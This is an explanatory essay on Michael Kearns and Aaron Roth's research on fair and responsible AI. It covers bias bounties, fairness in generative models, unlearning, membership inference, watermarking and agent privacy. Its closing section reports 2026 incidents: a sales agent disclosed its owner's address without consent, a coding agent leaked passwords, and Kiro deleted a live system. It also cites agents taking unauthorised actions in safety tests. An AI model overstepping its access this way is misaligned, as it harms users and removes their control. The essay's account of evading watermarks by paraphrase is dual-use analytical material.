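Kearns and Roth think it is healthy for outsiders to test commercial AI, but they would like more cooperation. Usually the outsiders work in private and publish their results, and the developer then has to work out whether they are right and what to fix. Software companies once had a similar relationship with hackers, and many now run "bug bounties", which reward people for reporting security flaws. A bias bounty rewards people for finding groups on which a model performs badly. Twitter held one in 2021 for its image-cropping program, with written entries and human judges.

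Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, designed a version in which a program judges the entries and repairs the model. All three listed both Penn and AWS as affiliations. An entrant submits a rule that picks out a group and a new model that does better on that group. The new model proves that improvement is possible, which it may not be for a group such as blurry photographs. The rule lets the system check the claim on held-out data, so that nobody can win by collecting a few unlucky cases. The system accepts an entry if the following product is large enough:

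(group's share of the population) × (old error on the group − new error on the group)

It then uses the new model for members of the group and the old one for everyone else. The product of the group's share of the population and the drop in its error is also the amount by which the total error falls. If a group makes up 10% of the population and its error drops from 30% to 20%, the total falls by 1 percentage point. Error can't go below zero, so a model that starts with 28% error allows at most 28 gains of this size. A company that pays $10,000 per point would know in advance that it would pay no more than $280,000 to improve such a model.

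An improvement for one group can harm another that overlaps with it. Suppose women are half the population and the system has already adopted a model with 15% error for them. Someone then submits a model for people under 25, who are 30% of each sex. It cuts the error for young men from 35% to 10% but raises it for young women from 15% to 25%. The error for young people as a whole falls, so the system accepts the entry, but the error for all women rises to 18%. The system then compares the new model with its earlier versions on every group it has already accepted. Because the error for women was lower before, it returns them to the earlier version, while young men keep the new model.

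This method avoids the trade-off between fairness and accuracy that appeared in the college and lending examples, where the developer had to choose one model from a fixed family. With this method, the model can grow with each entry, and every accepted entry lowers the total error. Small groups still get little protection because the product includes the group's size, as it did in the subgroup audit.

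The guarantees also require a lot of held-out data. Under the paper's formula, judging 1,000 entries with 95% confidence takes about 690 million records at a threshold of 1 point and about 690,000 at a threshold of 10 points. At 1 point, a million entries would need only about 1.7 times as many records as 1,000 entries, so the design is better suited to a long-running bounty than to one with a small threshold. The formula is conservative, and the researchers mention a refinement that would reduce the 1-point figure about tenfold.

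### How the bounty worked in practice

Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the system on census records from four American states, using tasks such as predicting employment or income. The data sets had between 22,000 and 197,000 people, and the researchers held back a fifth of each for testing. They began with a deliberately crude model and submitted improvements for 11 groups defined by race, sex and age. After the system accepted an improvement for a group, that group's error on the held-out data did not rise.

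Groups that nobody had submitted yet had no such protection. In Oregon, the error for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders rose considerably when the system adopted models for young and middle-aged people. The order of the entries also affected the results. Two runs on the New York data with the groups in different orders had total errors only 0.04 points apart, but the error for black people differed by 6.5 points.

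In spring 2022, 83 Penn undergraduates in 36 teams tried the system in a class that required only introductory programming. The most successful teams combined their own exploration of the data with automated searches. One of them reduced the error from 28.0% to 16.7% with 15 accepted entries. The first two, new models for men and for women, covered everyone in the data and reduced the error to 17.0%. The other 13, for groups such as accountants and estate agents, reduced it by another 0.3 percentage points in total. Some of those small gains may be due to luck, because the trial left out the safeguards against overfitting and showed students their results on the held-out data.

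A bounty of this kind would not have found the hospital's problem. The held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so if that source has no recordings with the equipment's noise, no entrant can show that the model fails on them. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They suggest that if a group's error stays high after many people have tried to reduce it, the company should collect better data on that group.

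Entering also takes data and skill. The students could search census tables column by column for groups with high error, but this is much harder with the images and sound that many AWS services handle. A nurse who notices that the service garbles one doctor's notes could not enter without training a better model. The researchers propose an interface that would build the rule and the model for people who point out failures.

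### Who controls the scrutiny

*The Ethical Algorithm* leaves people to choose fairness goals, and a company that runs its own bounty makes many of those choices itself. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), a review of existing programmes and research, reports the objection that such companies have a potential conflict of interest and little incentive to act on what entrants find. The objection comes from work on AI's harms to queer people, which calls for communities to own the bounties.

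The design by Globus-Harris and colleagues partly addresses this, because the system adopts valid improvements automatically and managers can't shelve them. But the company still chooses the data, the task, the measure of error and the payment. Raji and Buolamwini chose their own photographs and published without Amazon's permission. In a bounty, they would have had to work with Amazon's data and supply a better gender classifier, and the public might never have learned the error rates.

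Kearns and Roth argue that cooperation between developers and the people who find problems gets those problems fixed sooner. They also point out that Amazon has made commitments to the White House on external testing. This is a good argument for holding bounties, but not for replacing independent audits with them. Globus-Harris and colleagues themselves call outside activism one of the strongest forces for change while regulation is weak.

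The same question arises when Amazon hires its own testers. Amazon uses third parties to look for weaknesses in its Nova models, and in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) the company reports that external reviewers agreed the model was safe to release. Outsiders have more freedom to test Amazon's newest model, Ergo, because it was released with open weights on 1 December (Amazon, 2026). Anyone with enough computing power can test it on their own machines.

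Few people have that much computing power, and most AWS services remain closed. Before they joined Amazon, Kearns and Roth proposed that regulators conduct audits. This would address the conflict of interest more directly, because a regulator could choose its own test data and would not depend on the company for payment.

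## Handling generative models and agents

An auditor can count the mistakes of a loan model or a transcription service because each case has a right answer, such as whether the borrower repaid or which word the speaker said. A large language model, which writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, usually has no such answer to match. In his 2023 essay on generative AI, Kearns argues that this makes fairness much harder to define, measure and enforce.

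His example is a model continuing a sentence about a Dr. Hanson, who has just studied a patient's chart. By analogy with the lender, a developer might require the model to call Dr. Hanson "he" and "she" about equally often, to avoid perpetuating the stereotype that doctors are men. The same rule would seem to apply to nurses, pilots, carpenters and every other occupation. Estimating one pronoun rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 completions, so testing 300 occupations with a single sentence pattern would take about 115,000.

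The rule is also sometimes wrong. If the prompt mentions Dr. Hanson's beard, "he" is the natural choice, and a model that used "he" for half the players in the Women's National Basketball Association would be making mistakes. Tone is even harder to handle, because a model might write about women with slightly less enthusiasm than about men, and the sentiment analysis software available to researchers in 2023 could detect only much coarser differences.

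### Fixing the use first

Kearns's main answer is to decide what the model is for before choosing how to test it. He imagines a marketer who uses a language model as a virtual focus group. The marketer describes hypothetical people by age, gender, occupation and location, and asks which of two products each would prefer. A developer might let this model keep the correlations between gender and taste, because they are what the marketer wants to learn. The developer could also filter out anything remotely offensive, since heavy censorship does little harm to a focus group on products.

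When a model has a narrow use, developers also have a standard to measure it against. Suppose that in a real survey 60% of women and 40% of men choose the first product. The model should produce roughly those figures for its simulated women and men. Equal figures would be useless to the marketer, and figures of 95% and 5% would exaggerate the difference into a stereotype.

Kearns and Peter Hallinan presented this approach in late 2023 at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference. According to AWS's summary (2023), they stressed defining each use narrowly, matching precautions to the risk, and consulting stakeholders. AWS continued to teach the approach, and a session listed in AWSInsider's *AWS re:Invent 2024 top responsible AI sessions* (2024) starts an evaluation plan by defining the use before assessing risks, choosing measurements and building the test data.

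The advice suits AWS, whose customers build its models into products with specific purposes. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, whose users may want a poem, a contract or a shopping list. Nobody can list all those uses in advance, and some may require opposite treatment. The correlations that make the focus group useful would do harm if an employer asked the same assistant which of two job openings to mention to a woman. The assistant would have to infer the use from the conversation, and its developer would also have to test whether it does so correctly.

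Developers can still test a model for specific risky uses. Kearns suggests testing it for fairness in lending before anyone uses it to make loans, and developers can do the same for hiring or medicine without listing every harmless use. But this testing misses risky uses that nobody anticipated. Kearns expected this problem to shrink as specialised products replaced open-ended chatbots, a change he called perhaps the greatest defence of all. Specialised products did arrive, especially coding tools, but so did more general ones. In the 2025 Amazon Science essay *Scientific frontiers of agentic AI*, he describes a personal assistant that could in principle use anything on the internet.

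### Toxic output and invented citations

For offensive content, Kearns proposes guardrail models. People label examples of toxic text, and the guardrail model learns from these examples to detect similar text in the main model's training data, user prompts or output. He thinks output is generally the easiest of the three to control because the training data and prompts vary so widely.

Guardrails require human-labelled data and block some harmless text. Suppose one output in 1,000 is toxic, and a guardrail catches 95% of those but blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million outputs, it blocks 950 toxic ones and 9,990 harmless ones, and misses 50 toxic ones. A stricter setting would miss fewer toxic outputs but block more harmless ones. The labels also reflect somebody's view of what is offensive. Kearns asks, for instance, whether a system should suppress offensive text that is clearly marked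 as a quotation.

He also recommends cleaning the training data, arguing that a model cannot generate offensive phrases if its data contain none. That claim is too strong, because he explains earlier in the essay that a model can write "a great storm" without ever having seen those words together, and that text can offend without inflammatory words.

Invented citations have a different cause. When asked about papers by Michael Kearns, a 2023 language model generated likely words instead of looking anything up, and produced realistic titles for papers that did not exist. With retrieval-augmented generation, a program first finds relevant entries in a trusted database and adds them to the prompt, so the model has real references to work from. But someone has to maintain the database, every answer takes an extra step, and the model can still misdescribe a real paper.

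### Taking data out of a trained model

An artist may object that a model was trained on their pictures, or a licence for some of the training data may expire. Deleting the files doesn't change a model that has already been trained on them. In *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023), Achille, Kearns and colleagues compare methods for removing the data's effects from the model.

The simplest way to remove data from a trained model is to retrain it from scratch without that data. This removes every trace, but it costs far too much to repeat for each request, and the new model may behave differently enough to disrupt other software that relies on the old one. "Unlearning" instead adjusts the finished model to cancel the estimated influence of the data. It costs much less, but the estimates are unreliable for large networks, so the developer can't be sure that the influence is gone. A wider review, *Open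 Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), still listed disgorgement and unlearning as open problems.

Before training, a developer can split the data into shards, then train a submodel on each and combine their answers. To remove a picture, the developer retrains only the submodel that used it. In image-classification experiments that Achille and colleagues cite, a removal took as little as 0.3% of the work of full retraining. But each submodel is weaker because it learns from less data, and running many of them can slow down every answer.

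The saving also depends on how the data are spread across the shards. With 100 shards, one picture affects one submodel. An artist's 50 pictures, scattered at random, would affect about 40, and 500 pictures would affect nearly all of them. The developer could put all of the artist's work in one shard and drop it when asked, but a submodel trained on only one kind of picture tends to perform poorly.

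Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single item has much effect. Achille and colleagues call it in many ways the "gold standard", because in principle it leaves nothing to remove. Their example is a model that would come out nearly the same without any of a particular artist's works. As they later acknowledge, the guarantee weakens quickly for groups of items, as it does for repeated releases. If ε is 0.1 for each picture, an output can be up to e^5 (about 148) times as likely with an artist's 50 pictures as without them, which is almost no guarantee.

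The noise also reduces accuracy, especially on rare subjects and small groups of people, because the model depends heavily on its few examples of them, so protecting privacy can make a model less fair. When Achille and colleagues wrote, nobody had shown that the method worked for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. AWS does use it in Clean Rooms ML, a secure environment for working with private data sets. Kearns discussed Clean Rooms ML in TWIML AI's *Responsible AI in the Generative Era with Michael Kearns*, another podcast episode sponsored by AWS.

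Replacing the data with synthetic imitations worked less well. Achille and colleagues trained a flower classifier on generated pictures, and it was right 52% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on the real pictures.

An output filter compares each output with the protected material and blocks anything too similar, without changing the model. The developer therefore has to keep that material and decide what counts as similar. Kearns points out that a model may reproduce code from its training data with only the variable names changed, which a search for exact copies would miss. A looser standard catches such code but may also block work that belongs to someone else. Filtering and disgorgement also address different complaints. A filter does not help an artist who objects to the use of their pictures in training. Even after disgorgement, a model may produce something close to a text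 it never used, because those words were the likely answer anyway.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Outsiders can sometimes detect whether a particular record was in a model's training data by using a statistical test called a membership inference attack. The test exploits the tendency of models to be more confident about examples they were trained on. If a loan model predicts with 100% confidence that an applicant will default, that application and its outcome may have been in its training data.

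However, a model can be confident about an easy record it has never seen, so high confidence alone is weak evidence that the record was in its training data. The leading attack, LiRA, accounts for this by training "shadow models", which imitate the target but learn from different samples of data, to estimate how confident a model would be about a record it had not seen. The attack can require dozens or hundreds of shadow models and works best when the attacker knows the target's design, which makes it impractical against large commercial models.

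Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, a team that includes Kearns and Roth, use one extra model instead. They collect records that were not in the training data, note the target's confidence s in the correct answer for each, and train the extra model to predict a threshold q that only a small share α of such records would exceed. To learn it, the model minimises

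loss = max{α(q − s), (1 − α)(s − q)}

If α is 0.1%, the penalty for a threshold that is too low is 999 times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. This raises the threshold q until only about one unseen record in 1,000 has a confidence above it. The attacker then flags any record whose confidence reaches the threshold for that record.

The team tried this on a model that sorts photographs from ImageNet, a large collection, into 1,000 categories. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 99.64% of the pictures the new attack flagged were in the training data, against 98.73% for LiRA with eight shadow models. These percentages, which assume that half the tested pictures were training pictures, understate the difference between the attacks. The new attack found about 28% of the training pictures and LiRA about 8%. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller collection, the new attack did far worse than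 LiRA, with 64.48% against 93.70%, possibly because it had too few examples to learn from.

The chance that an accusation is correct depends on how many of the tested records were in the training data, so the 99.64% figure does not apply to every audit. If only 1% of the records were in the training data, about 74% of the attack's accusations would be correct. Bertran and colleagues tested only models that classify images or tables. Their method needs the target model's confidence scores, which a chatbot that returns only text doesn't provide.

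### Watermarks

A teacher may want to know whether a model wrote an essay. Kearns expected an arms race between trained detectors and language models, which the detectors might lose because developers build the models to write like people. He was more intrigued by watermarks. At each step, the system secretly divides the possible next words into a green list and a red list, each with about half the probability, and the model draws only from the green list. A person who doesn't know the lists would pick a green word about half the time, so the chance that a person's ten-word sentence is all green is about (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

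This calculation treats every word as an independent coin toss, which is not always realistic. After "Once upon a", almost everyone writes "time", so the likely next words can't be divided equally. The figure also applies to one sentence chosen in advance. In an essay of 50 such sentences, a human writer has about a 5% chance of producing at least one that is all green. Longer passages help, since 20 green words in a row would occur by chance about once in a million. But the developer has to build the watermark in and provide a way to check it, and someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave it out.

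Paraphrasing breaks the simple test. If a student replaces three of the ten words, the sentence has only a 1 in 8 chance of remaining all green. Counting green words over a longer text is more robust. A person writing 200 words would use about 100 green ones, give or take 7. If a student replaces 60 words of a watermarked text that long, about 170 will still be green. If the lists depend on the previous word, each replacement can also change whether the next word is green, and the count could fall to about 140, which would still be very unlikely by chance. But if a student has another model rewrite the whole text, the count will return to about 100.

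The predicted arms race has begun. Kearns and Roth describe a market for AI-generated scientific papers and another for AI tools that detect them in Amazon Science's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*.

### What agents should share

An agent is an AI system that acts for someone, for example by booking flights, sending messages or changing software. In his 2025 essay for Amazon Science, Kearns asks how much of its context (the information in its working memory) one agent should share with another. A traveller's agent might tell an airline's agent when the traveller would pay for an upgrade. It should not reveal the traveller's savings, even though they might help predict that decision. Kearns regards an instruction to keep financial details private as a stopgap.

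He expects agents to communicate in embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place items with similar meanings close together. For example, an agent could summarise its owner's taste as the average of the embeddings of restaurants where the owner has eaten. Averaging discards detail, but it can still reveal a single visit to a restaurant or, if the list were of clinics, to a clinic. If the agent sends the average for ten restaurants and, a week later, the average for those ten and one more, a recipient who knows both counts can multiply the new average by 11 and subtract 10 times the old one to get the exact embedding of the eleventh restaurant.

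Adding noise would hide the visit but make the summary of the owner's taste less accurate. Kearns suggests differential privacy as one possible remedy, and says researchers have only begun to study what embeddings reveal. Agents also have no common embedding yet, since each model has its own and companies often treat theirs as proprietary.

### Bargaining

The agents will often have different goals. A traveller wants a cheap room and the hotel wants a high price, so the traveller's agent needs to know what its owner would pay for. Economists usually begin with a utility function, which assigns a value to every outcome, but few people could write one down. Some people can only choose between concrete offers, such as a middle seat for $200 and a first-class seat for $2,000.

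Kearns doubts that theories of perfectly rational bargainers will predict what AI agents do. His example is the ultimatum game, in which Alice proposes how to split $10 with Bob, and neither gets anything if Bob refuses. A rational Bob would accept a penny, so a rational Alice would offer one. In experiments, people usually offer between $3 and $5, and often reject offers well below $3. Kearns cites an early study in which language models behaved almost exactly like people, and proposes starting from behavioural economics, which studies what people actually do.

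In a later study described by Dartmouth (2026), agents were much more likely than people to accept a default option, and highlighting one of several options strongly influenced their choices. A seller could exploit both tendencies. They also weaken the case for a virtual focus group, because its answers might depend on which product the marketer lists first or highlights.

Human behaviour is also not always what an owner would want. An agent that rejects $1 out of $10 has cost its owner a dollar, but if sellers learn that it accepts anything, they will offer it a penny. Kearns hopes that economists can design rules that make such calculation unnecessary. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them, though an agent still has to know that value.

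### Access rules and the incidents of 2026

Kearns thinks agents will also need their owners' common sense about access. He locks his house when he leaves, unless he is only watering the plants, and sometimes leaves his office open with valuables inside because he trusts the people on his floor. Someone may share a Netflix password with friends but never a bank password. Computer scientists already have good formal languages for access rules, but people have trouble putting the rules they follow into words.

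*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports a case like this from autumn 2026. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's Muse agent sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent a message saying that Robb was there. Robb needed a rule that Muse could share his address only after he had agreed to a time, which most people wouldn't think to state. A rule against ever sharing it would have made pickup from his home impossible. A toxicity guardrail would not have helped because the messages contained nothing offensive.

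Coding agents have also leaked secrets. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, read far more of the computer's settings than it needed and leaked live passwords. Both agents leaked ordinary text rather than embeddings, so the subtler risk that Kearns describes remains a concern for the future.

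The Financial Times reported that Amazon engineers had let Kiro, an AWS coding agent, make changes that led to a 13-hour outage in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon replied that the outage affected one service in one region of mainland China. It blamed an engineer's unexpectedly broad permissions, "not an AI autonomy issue", and said the same could have happened with any developer tool. The Decoder notes that AWS reportedly made peer review of such changes mandatory only after the outage.

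Amazon is right that tighter permissions would probably have prevented the outage, but this doesn't rule out a fault in the agent. Choosing the right permissions is the problem Kearns describes, and a careful engineer with the same access would normally hesitate before deleting a live system.

Better rules would not be enough for an agent that ignores them. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reports that agents took unauthorised actions in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. In his essay, Kearns concentrates on helping people state what they want and says little about agents that go beyond it.

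### AI-written proofs

In the March 2026 essay for Amazon Science, Kearns and Roth also describe using an AI agent to write a 50-page mathematical paper in three weeks instead of months. They gave it rough sketches of the proofs and corrected what it wrote. It found a useful intermediate result that they hadn't known about, but it kept proposing to return to a task they had told it was finished. They estimated that such tools' proofs were right only about three-quarters of the time. AI has since become much better at mathematics, which reduces the problem of errors but doesn't resolve their concerns about training junior researchers and peer review. Doctoral students have traditionally learned to judge proofs by struggling to write their own, so Kearns and Roth suggest that junior researchers write some papers without AI and learn to use the tools separately. They see peer review mainly as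 a way to direct researchers' scarce attention to the most promising work, and conferences now receive far more polished but poor papers than reviewers can handle. They want computers to check the proofs so that reviewers can concentrate on whether a result is interesting. However, a tool that writes only correct proofs could still make the number of papers grow faster, and most of them could be uninteresting.
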